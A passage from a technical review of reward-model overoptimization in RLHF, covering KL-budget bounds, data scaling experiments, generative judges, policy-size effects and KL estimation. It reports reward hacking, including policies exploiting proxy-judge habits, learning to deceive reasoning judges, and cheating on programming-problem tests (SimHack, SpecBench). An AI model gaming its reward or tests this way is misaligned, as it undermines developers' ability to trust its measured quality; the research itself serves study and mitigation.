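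### Two ceilings on the gain

The first ceiling comes from the KL budget.

1. Take any quantity f that depends on the chosen answer. Its average under the optimized policy is at most K + ln(average of exp(f) under the reference policy). This follows from the result behind DPO: the policy proportional to p₀ × exp(f) maximizes the average of f minus the KL divergence, and the maximum equals that logarithm.
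2. Let f be t × (gold reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The reference policy's gold rewards are normally distributed, so the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2).
3. Putting this into step 1 and dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

A perfect reward model would come close to this ceiling. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, so the ceiling is 3.44σ. A perfect reward model would always pick the best of the 1,000 samples, which averages 3.24σ if quality is normally distributed.

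Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved the same ceiling for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. No optimization algorithm can exceed it. With moderately heavier tails, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to K.

The second ceiling comes from the data, and it is new.

1. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
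2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are admissible. Even if the comparisons revealed every reward exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the best of these. Let Z be that answer's lead over μ, or zero if none of them is above μ.
3. exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − μ)) over the admissible compared answers. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).
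4. The exponential function curves upward, so exp(t × average of Z) is no larger than the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier inequality with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best t now gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

With p = 1, this ceiling is 4.5σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.9σ for 100,000. Both ceilings hold for noisy labels and for any way of training a proxy on them.

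### What the comparisons can guarantee

A ceiling might lie far above what any policy can reach, so Aouad and colleagues also construct a case with a guaranteed gain. They pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, so the labels give a complete ranking. With M = 100,000, there are 447 answers and 99,681 pairs. The reference policy picks at random from the admissible ranked answers. The optimized policy draws about exp(K) of them at random and keeps the highest-ranked, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K nats. Once exp(K) exceeds the number of admissible ranked answers, about p√(2M), a larger budget brings no further gain.

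The guaranteed gain is

c × σ√min(K, ln(p√(2M)))

provided that p√(2M) is at least 4. With noisy labels, the ranking uses each answer's share of comparisons won, and c also depends on the amount of noise. As K and p√(2M) grow without limit, c approaches √2, which matches the ceilings except for the square root on M. For data of ordinary size the guarantee is much weaker. The constant in their proof is below 0.1, so the guaranteed gain is at least 15 times smaller than the ceiling.

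### From the ceilings to a KL budget

The two ceilings meet where K = ln(1 + 2pM). A smaller budget leaves potential gain unused, and in the model a larger one can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues drop the constants and recommend K ~ ln(pM).

Under this rule, doubling the data adds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget, and ten times the data adds 2.3 nats. These increments are the same for any fixed p. For best-of-n, KL divergence is roughly ln n − 1, so following the rule means increasing n in proportion to M.

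The total budget is much less certain than the increments suggest. For p = 1 and M = 100,000, the ceiling puts the useful limit at ln M, or 11.5 nats, but the construction guarantees further gains only up to ln √M, or 5.8 nats. These limits correspond to n of about 270,000 and 860 samples, respectively. Aouad and colleagues describe their bounds as tight because the predicted gains differ only by a factor of √2, but the KL limits differ by a factor of 2, which roughly squares the number of samples.

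Nobody has measured p either. At p = 0.01, the same formulas give 1.2 to 6.9 nats, or n from about 8 to 2,700. It isn't clear how to measure p for a language model, because its answers to a new prompt are almost never among those people have compared. Taken literally, p would be close to zero and preference data would be worthless. The parameter stands in for the reward model's ability to accurately score answers outside its training data, which the formulas otherwise leave out.

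The increase of 0.7 nats per doubling is also uncertain. If the true limit follows the lower bound, doubling the data adds only 0.35 nats, and n should grow with √M.

### An experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. A third of the prompts were about coding. The researchers split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, which the gold model labeled.

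They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and scored them with both models. For each proxy, they searched a grid of n up to 8,192 for the highest average gold reward. They fitted that maximum as a + b√(ln M) across ten values of M.

They repeated this with a second optimization method, exponential tilting, which weights each of the 8,192 answers in proportion to exp(proxy reward/τ). They also repeated it for the two smaller proxies with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean labels.

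| Proxy | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², tilting | Better fit: √(ln M) or ln M? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | 0.992 | 0.991 | √(ln M) |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 | ln M |
| 1.7 billion | clean | 0.989 | 0.989 | √(ln M) |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 | √(ln M) |
| 4 billion | clean | 0.972 | 0.970 | √(ln M) |

The R² columns are for √(ln M). The 97% to 99% that the abstract reports covers only the clean labels.

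The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M or M. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, linear fits had an R² of 0.571 in M, 0.803 in √M, 0.990 in ln M and 0.992 in √(ln M). The case for √(ln M) over ln M is much weaker. With clean labels, its advantage was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels, √(ln M) had the higher R², but under tilting the difference was not significant.

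The two forms are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M over this range. If both curves start and end at the same points, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice matters somewhat more for extrapolation. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, √(ln M) predicts a further gain equal to 59% of the rise already observed, and ln M predicts 74%. Under either form, each further tenfold increase in data should bring a modest improvement.

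The fit supports the theory less than the R² values suggest, because a and b are free parameters. The experiment therefore tests only the shape of the gain's growth, not the size that the theory predicts for a given σ and p.

The pairs also differ from those in the lower-bound construction, because Aouad and colleagues used each training answer in only one pair. In their own model, such data would be nearly useless. The better of two random answers averages 0.56σ above the mean, and nothing distinguishes one winner from another, so the gain could never exceed 0.56σ however many pairs there were. Real reward models keep improving because they learn what good answers have in common. The logarithm in the experiment may therefore have a different cause from the one in the proof.

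The low end of the range may also be unrepresentative. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, and updated the reward model once per 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed only one update. The numbers of comparisons, prompts and training steps therefore all grew together. Gao and colleagues' check with repeated data suggests that more steps alone don't explain the improvement, but the experiment can't show whether another 300 pairs on old prompts would help as much as 300 on a new one.

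Gold scores for individual prompts weren't normally distributed either. In four examples the researchers examined, the longer tail was toward low scores, so the best of many answers probably beat the average by less than the normal model implies.

### The height of the peak doesn't give its location

The advice concerns the location of the peak, but the experiment fits only its height, not the best n itself.

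Under the quadratic formula for best-of-n, the height of the peak is α × d*/2, so the height would determine the peak's location if α, the curve's initial slope, stayed constant. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises by 40%. If the peak's height rose by the same percentage and α didn't change, d* would also rise by 40%, and the KL divergence at the peak would roughly double. But more data could also make the reward model better at ranking ordinary answers, which would raise α. If α rose by 40%, the height would rise by 40% with no change in d*.

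A direct test would plot the best n against M. With 500 times as much data, the best n should be 500 times higher if it grows in proportion to M, and only about 22 times higher if it grows with √M. Each estimate of the best n would be noisy because gold reward is so flat near its maximum, but a 500-fold change should still be visible.

However, the grid ends at best-of-8,192, or about 8 nats, which is too short for the largest version of the prediction. With p = 1, the recommended budget passes 8 nats at about 3,000 comparisons and reaches 12.6 nats at 300,000, which would take around 800,000 samples per prompt.

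Tilting adds less independent evidence than a second algorithm normally would, because it selects from the same 8,192 answers using the same proxy scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites earlier proofs that, for bounded rewards, best-of-n and tilted policies become nearly identical as optimization increases, so the close match between the two R² columns is unsurprising. Neither method changes the policy's weights, so neither can reach answers that the reference policy would almost never write. Aouad and colleagues name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

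### A model without overoptimization

The theory guarantees that gold reward never falls when the proxy is the posterior mean, which scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. On average, any policy's proxy reward then equals its gold reward, so raising one raises the other. The gold-reward curve climbs and then levels off, so a developer who exceeded the budget would waste computation without making the answers worse.

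The posterior mean gives an average score to an answer that nobody has compared, while a real reward model, which is a neural network, may give it an extremely high one. The warning that a KL budget above ln(pM) risks overoptimization therefore comes from earlier experiments, not from these theorems.

The model also understates the harm from ignorance, because an answer chosen at random earns μ, the same as the reference policy. A language model's reference policy gives mostly competent answers, whereas a random string of text is gibberish. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related model that includes this difference. In that model, an agent that optimizes hard for a nearly uninformative objective ends up with a more or less arbitrary outcome, which is far worse than what an untrained policy would produce.

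Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding this can require an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable proxy with very little information can still improve on the starting policy if something limits the optimization. A KL budget needs to manage this rise and fall. But their theorem shows only that a suitable limit exists, and gives no formula for how it should grow with the data.

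The bound on gold reward has a peak once it accounts for the proxy's errors. Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates quality more as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Gold reward is then at most σ√(2K) minus δ times the KL divergence of a policy optimized for gold reward, where δ measures the overestimation. If that divergence is about equal to K, the bound has the same form as Gao and colleagues' quadratic and peaks at K = σ²/(2δ²). If more data shrinks δ in proportion to 1/√M, as it does for many statistical errors, the KL budget should grow in proportion to M, much faster than ln M. The right rule therefore depends on how quickly extra data reduces the overestimation.

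### A rival rule for best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze best-of-n with an imperfect reward model, and in their theory too many samples do make the answers worse. They bound the shortfall from a good comparison policy by the sum of two terms, leaving out constants and logarithms:

C/n + ε√n

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers. The coverage C is larger when the reference policy is less likely to write the answers that the good policy favors. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because the answer selected from a larger sample is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3).

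Huang and colleagues treat the reward model as given, so they have no M. If its error falls in proportion to 1/√M, their best n grows with the cube root of M. That gives three candidate rules:

| Basis of the rule | n grows in proportion to | KL added by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues' ceiling | M | 2.3 nats |
| Aouad and colleagues' guaranteed gain | √M | 1.2 nats |
| Huang and colleagues' bound, with error falling as 1/√M | M^(1/3) | 0.8 nats |

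All three rules add a fixed number of nats for each tenfold increase in data, but that number varies by a factor of three between them. The third rule minimizes a worst-case bound, so a particular reward model's true peak may be elsewhere. Huang and colleagues say that it may be impossible in practice to know where overoptimization begins, especially for a single prompt. Their alternative to best-of-n separates the strength of the optimization from the number of samples, so more samples can't push the guaranteed quality below a fixed level. A developer still has to choose the strength.

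For best-of-n, the choice between the rules makes little difference to the gain. Suppose a developer measured a peak at n = 147 with 10,000 comparisons and now has 100,000. The three rules give n of about 1,470, 465 and 317. If the quadratic formula holds and the true peak is at 1,470, stopping at 317 loses under 2% of the attainable gain, and staying at 147 loses about 4%. It makes sense to start from a measured peak, which avoids having to know p, and to use the smallest of the three increments.

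### Comparisons of unequal value

Rules based on M treat all comparisons as equally informative. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) tested how much the choice of pairs matters. The researchers generated N answers to each prompt with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored them with another reward model treated as the ground truth, and paired the best answer with a random one. A proxy trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

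The rule K ~ ln(pM) would give the second proxy a budget 1.4 nats larger, although both were equally accurate. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to where gold reward peaks, so their peaks might differ. But a developer who changes how the pairs are chosen shouldn't expect the old relationship between M and the budget to hold. Aouad and colleagues' theorems also don't cover such pairs, because the theorems assume that pairs are chosen without information about rewards.

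Another option is to add comparisons that target known flaws in the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this with a policy trained to play a counselor in conversations with patients. In an earlier run, the researchers had identified habits that raised the policy's proxy reward, such as asking several questions in one reply. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so comparisons. In each new pair, a good reply without these habits beat a reply with at least one of them.

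Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. In a new run, quality on a separate counseling benchmark again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. This time the policy mostly exploited different habits. The result is consistent with a logarithmic rule, under which 50% more data adds only 0.4 nats to the budget and raises the peak by about 2%. It also suggests that a developer who patches a reward model still needs a stopping point for the next run.

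The increments in nats are probably of little use for PPO. Ten times the data would raise the 55-nat budget in the earlier PPO example by at most 2.3 nats, or 4%, whereas a 10% fall in β roughly doubled the budget. PPO also uses KL divergence on changes that don't increase the reward, but the theory describes policies that use it efficiently. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, for instance, ln M was only 6.9, but gold reward didn't collapse until about 200 nats.

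## Later experiments in which the peak moved with policy size

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggested that a developer could reuse a small policy's KL budget on a large one. But in two later studies, training that worked well for one policy size failed badly at another.

### Judges that write their verdicts

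In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov replaced the usual reward model with a generative one, a language model that reads two answers and writes out which is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. Earlier results gave some reason to expect such judges to withstand optimization. Optimization pushes a policy toward unfamiliar answers, and in *Generative Reward Models* (2024), trained judges of this kind were 10–45% better than Bradley-Terry reward models on unfamiliar tasks and about as accurate on familiar ones.

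The task was creative writing, and every model came from the Qwen3 family. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with the higher-voted story in each pair counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. The gold judge labeled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained on its labels.
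3. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and a proxy judge compared them in both orders. The trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts canceled out.
4. Every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, the gold judge rated the current policy by comparing its stories with others. The ratings are on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

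Each proxy judge came in two versions. The answer-only version learned from labeled examples to give only a verdict. The reasoning version, trained with GRPO, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers paired four policy sizes with a 4-billion-parameter judge and five judge sizes with a 4-billion-parameter policy. They ran each of the eight distinct pairings with both versions of the judge.

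### Earlier peaks for larger policies

With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the larger policies peaked much earlier:

| Policy size | Peak with reasoning judge | Lead in peak rating with answer-only judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | near the end, about step 460 | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | near the end, about step 460 | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | about step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
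| 8 billion | about step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

The 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating by the judge it trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,972. By the gold judge's ratings, the step-320 version would win about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 version.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, which is what Gao and colleagues had expected but didn't find. The last column fits this explanation, since the reasoning judge's disadvantage grew with policy size. But the curves don't identify a cause, and greater capability doesn't always bring more exploitation. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, although that comparison doesn't show when a policy peaks during training.

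The peak locations are also uncertain, because each comes from a single run and the ratings are noisy. Between steps 450 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating fell by 76 points, while the same policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge gained 128. Noise of this size could easily move an apparent peak by several measurements. It is less likely to explain the whole gap between steps 130 and 320, but only repeated runs could rule that out.

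The peak also depended on the size of the judge. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 with a reasoning judge of its own size, but at step 460 with one twice as large. No run paired the 8-billion-parameter policy with a larger judge, so the peak might stay at the same step if a developer enlarged the judge along with the policy.

### Steps without a usable KL record

These peaks are measured in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the peaks for different policy sizes agreed in KL divergence. Both results could hold if the 8-billion-parameter policy reaches the same KL divergence in 130 steps as the 4-billion-parameter policy does in 320. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the larger policy's KL divergence grew more slowly, but online DPO could behave differently.

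The KL records can't settle the matter. For at least some of the plots, the original analysis smoothed the KL values before saving them, and some saved values are negative, which a KL divergence can't be. The files also don't record the training step for each value, so the researchers had to match values to steps using the gold ratings. Rafailov had previously fitted the PPO formula to offline DPO results, but here he and his co-authors leave their KL fits in an archive and choose not to treat them as quantitative evidence.

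The researchers fitted the height of the peak to policy size, judge size and judge version. With answer-only judges, each doubling of policy size is associated with a peak about 186 points higher, and each doubling of judge size with one about 145 points higher. The fit has six coefficients and is based on 16 runs, and the researchers didn't use it to predict a new run. It doesn't predict where the peak occurs.

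The experiment on penalty weights doesn't establish a stopping point either. With an answer-only judge, the researchers tried five values of τ from 0.1 down to 0.002. The smallest gave the highest gold rating, about 1,120 points, compared with fewer than 400 for the largest. But these runs ended at step 260, well before the peaks in the main runs with answer-only judges. All five policies may still have been improving, in which case the one with the weakest penalty scored highest because it improved fastest. A developer who used τ = 0.002 for a longer run might go past the peak.

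### Answer-only judges and peaks at the edge of the record

With answer-only judges, larger policies reached higher gold ratings at every size tested, and their peaks came late:

| Policy size | Answer-only judge size | Peak step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 420 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 460 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 430 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 450 |

The ratings stop at about step 460, so the highest recorded point may not be the true peak. An 8-billion-parameter policy can evidently peak after step 130, but these runs can't show whether policy size affects the peak beyond step 460.

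Liu and colleagues trained for longer, up to 1,200 steps, and every policy trained against an answer-only judge eventually overoptimized. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, while a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues used GRPO and different tasks, so the steps at which their policies peaked don't apply to the creative writing runs. But their results make it more likely that the answer-only runs on creative writing stopped too soon to show a clear decline.

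The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning judges, since gold reward didn't fall in the runs where Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive such judges. The proxy judges in those runs had first trained on the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the judges with reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies overoptimized. So how a judge learned to reason may matter more than whether it reasons.

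### The more accurate judge often gave the worse policy

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on more held-out story pairs than the answer-only judge did. But the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of the eight pairings. Its average advantage across all eight was 126 points, and in five pairings the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero. Those intervals account for uncertainty in the recorded comparisons but not for variation between training runs.

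Accuracy was also misleading within a single judge's training. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy against each version. The step-250 version, at 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the step-300 version, at 82.3%. A developer who picks the judge with the best validation score may therefore get a lower peak.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge depends on the gold judge, which is an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the answer-only proxies. When a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from two of the pairings, the answer-only runs' stories won only 42 of 80 times.

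The gold judge's accuracy had also been tested only on human-written stories. When both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. People who read several of these stories might well have put the peak earlier.

### A collapse at the middle size

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found a less regular effect of policy size. They trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries.

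Most of their runs replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. For an answer y, the training reward was

proxy reward − (τ / length of y) × ln p(y)

where τ now sets the strength of the bonus. The reference policy's probability p₀(y) no longer appears, so nothing in this reward directly limits the KL divergence.

| Policy size | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁷ |
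|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | stable | overoptimized | stable |
| 2.8 billion | stable | overoptimized | overoptimized |
| 6.9 billion | stable | overoptimized | stable |

Halving the lower learning rate didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter policy from collapsing, and with the entropy bonus it never beat its reference policy. It collapsed at KL levels that had been harmless for the other two sizes. Çağatan and Akgün plot these levels without giving figures in nats, and conclude that the usable KL budget varies with model size. Tightening PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't prevent overoptimization in this policy either, even though limits on each update had seemed to help in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

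The entropy bonus doesn't explain why the smallest policy did well, since that policy did about as well without it. Reversing the bonus, so that the policy got more reward for concentrating its probability, also worked at 1 billion parameters for some strengths. At 2.8 billion, no strength produced a stable improvement.

The peak did not move consistently in one direction as policy size increased, which makes it hard to forecast. A developer who tested only the smallest and largest policies would reasonably, but wrongly, have expected the same KL budget to work for the one in between.

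However, each setting had only one random seed, and Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that chance could account for the irregular order. The many failures at 2.8 billion parameters may not be independent, because those runs probably all used the same reward model. An unlucky random seed for that model could explain them all. In offline DPO with the same three model sizes and the same task, the smallest policy did worst.

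### Carrying a budget from a pilot to a larger policy

If larger policies peak earlier, a stopping point from a small pilot will be too late for the full-sized run, and stopping too late loses more gold reward than stopping too early. Suppose gold reward follows the PPO formula and d grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty. Stopping the 8-billion-parameter policy at step 320, the smaller policy's peak, would then lose 76% of the attainable gain, while stopping the 4-billion-parameter policy at step 130, the larger policy's peak, would lose 23%.

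Extrapolating from pilot runs of several sizes doesn't reliably predict where a larger policy will peak, at least with so few measurements. The peaks for the two smallest policies were too close to the end of the run to locate reliably. The remaining two were at step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. If each doubling of size moves the peak earlier by the same number of steps, a 16-billion-parameter policy would peak before training begins. If each doubling reduces the number of steps by the same factor, it would peak at about step 53.

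Small pilots can still be useful if the forecast accounts for how the large policy behaves before training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested this in *SimHack* on programming problems whose tests the policy could cheat. They predicted the onset of cheating, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions cheat.

Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probability that the policy will solve each problem correctly, cheat, or do neither. They trained it on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy to predict how a reward for one behavior changes the probabilities of the others, including on other problems. To forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter policy, they sampled its solutions before training, used them to set the starting probabilities, and simulated 100 runs for each of eight training recipes.

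The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the larger policy to predict the median of five others gave a larger average error, 23.5%, because onset varied so much from run to run. For one recipe both errors were zero, probably because cheating never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger policy.

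This variation between runs is a reason for caution about the creative-writing results. If peaks under learned judges vary as much, the difference between steps 320 and 460 could be due to chance, though the difference between steps 130 and 320 would be less likely to be.

SimHack forecasts the spread of cheating, not the peak of gold reward, and it relies on a detector that can label each solution as correct, cheating or neither. Developers usually have no such detector for stories and summaries scored by a learned reward model.

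## KL, steps, samples or compute: what to extrapolate along

The peaks in the creative-writing runs are measured in training steps, while those of Gao and colleagues are measured in KL divergence. To forecast a peak, a developer first has to choose an axis. Ideally, the axis can be measured during the run, gold reward follows a simple curve along it, and a peak found with one algorithm also holds for another. None of KL, steps, samples or compute meets all three conditions.

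| Axis | Measurable during a run? | Simple curve? | Same peak for another algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence or d | Yes, estimated from samples | Yes, with two coefficients | No |
| Training steps | Yes, exactly | Yes, if there is no KL penalty | No |
| Samples n | Yes, exactly | Yes, after conversion to d | No counterpart outside best-of-n |
| Proxy reward | Yes, except in DPO | Hard to model | Closer, but not the same |
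| Compute | Yes, exactly | Yes, for curves that level off | No, curves differ by recipe |

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so KL divergence is usually estimated by averaging ln(p/p₀) over a sample of the policy's answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared this average with several alternatives. Their policy was a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was about 6.76 nats.

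The plain average of ln(p/p₀) is correct in the long run, but some terms are negative, so a small sample can give a negative KL estimate. In 2020 John Schulman proposed adding p₀/p − 1 to each term, and many RLHF libraries now do this. The added quantity averages zero over the policy's answers and keeps every term at or above zero. But p₀/p is enormous for an answer that the reference policy writes often and the current policy almost never writes, so one such answer in the sample can dominate the average.

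Amini and colleagues instead propose computing the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer. This is possible because both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Adding up these divergences over the answer gives an estimate that is never negative and has no more variance than the plain average.

| Method | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
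|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| With Schulman's addition | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

These are averages over 512 prompts, with standard deviations. Amini and colleagues attribute the 6.28 to numerical instability. Even the plain average is precise enough for setting a KL budget, since an error of 0.16 nats is much smaller than the factor-of-two errors common in forecasting the peak.

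The source of the text matters more. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a token-by-token version of Schulman's method, notes that the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy itself. On any other text, such as the preference pairs in a DPO dataset, the result is still non-negative, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. Someone running DPO therefore has to sample answers from the policy to measure how far it has moved.

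The meaning of a KL budget also depends on whether the library sums or averages per-token KL over an answer. At 0.1 nats per token, the sum is 20 nats for a 200-token answer and 40 for a 400-token answer, so a policy can use up a summed KL budget just by writing longer answers.

The choice of estimator can shift the curve. Amini and colleagues trained 36 policies using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They estimated the penalty's gradient with the plain average for half of the policies and with the token-exact method for the other half. The token-exact method produced 76% of the policies that no other policy beat on both reward and KL divergence.

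### Forward and reverse KL

All these budgets use reverse KL, which averages ln(p/p₀) over the policy's answers and is large when the policy often writes things that the reference policy almost never wrote. Forward KL averages ln(p₀/p) over the reference policy's answers and is large when the policy has stopped writing answers that used to be common.

For small changes the two are nearly equal. For best-of-n, the density n·u^(n−1) gives a forward KL of n − 1 − ln n, which soon leaves reverse KL far behind:

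| n | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 |

Forward KL is so large because best-of-1,000 almost never returns an answer from the lower half of the ranking, where half of the reference policy's answers are.

Forward KL could be a convenient axis for DPO because measuring it doesn't require generating any answers. It needs answers from the reference policy, but if that policy was trained on the dataset's preferred answers, held-out preferred answers are a reasonable substitute. The average drop in their log-probability during DPO is approximately the forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rate when they plotted it against this drop. Budgets set in forward KL aren't interchangeable with budgets set in reverse KL.

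### PPO spends more KL for the same gain

Gao and colleagues suggest treating KL divergence as a resource, and PPO uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. Best-of-n only selects among samples from the reference policy, whereas each PPO step updates the policy produced by the previous step.

Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to steps. A curve that is simple in d is therefore just as simple in steps, which are easier to count. But a step count applies only to the setup it came from, because the learning rate, batch size and policy size all affect how far one step moves the policy. With a KL penalty, the relationship no longer holds, because the KL divergence levels off as training continues.

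KL divergence can also rise for reasons unrelated to reward. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with "Certainly!", which the reference policy did 1% of the time, and this changes neither the proxy score nor the gold score. This habit alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A developer who used a best-of-n peak at 4 nats as a PPO budget would have to stop before the answers had improved at all. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior substantially while adding very little KL divergence.

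Despite this, the curves for a single fixed algorithm were clean, presumably because the wasted share of KL divergence is similar from one PPO run to the next and the fitted coefficients absorb it.

### Proxy reward as the axis

PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward than when it is plotted against KL. This makes sense because both methods optimize proxy reward, while a habit like opening with "Certainly!" can raise KL without raising proxy reward. Early on, PPO needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. A best-of-n experiment, which requires no training, might still give a rough idea of the proxy reward at which to stop a PPO run.

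Gao and colleagues found proxy reward itself hard to extrapolate under both PPO and best-of-n. This makes it harder to plan a compute budget, but it matters less for deciding when to stop, because the proxy reward can be observed throughout the run.

The KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising gold reward, so a proxy-reward stopping point taken from an unpenalized run would end a penalized run too early. In those experiments, a KL budget carried over between penalty weights but not between algorithms, while a proxy-reward stopping point carried over better between algorithms than between penalty weights.

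Reward models also score on different scales. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs. A stopping point set in proxy reward needs a similar calibration before it can be reused with a new reward model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

So far the worry has been that a nat buys different amounts of reward in different runs. With the heavy-tailed errors that *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines, a tiny KL divergence can buy a huge proxy reward and no quality at all. The proof constructs such a policy:

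1. Pick a very high proxy reward t. Let P be the share of the reference policy's answers that score above it.
2. Raise the probability of those answers from P to c/t, and scale down all the others to make room.
3. The average proxy reward goes up by about c or more, because a share c/t of the answers now score at least t.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × ln((c/t)/P). With a heavy tail, P falls slowly enough that this goes to zero as t grows.

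Suppose that the initial policy writes overrated answers with a proxy reward of t with probability P = 1/t³, and that training must raise the mean proxy reward by 10 points. If t = 1,000, the trained policy has to write these answers 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, which takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If t = 1,000,000, the same gain takes only 0.0003 nats. If proxy reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it would take at least 50 nats.

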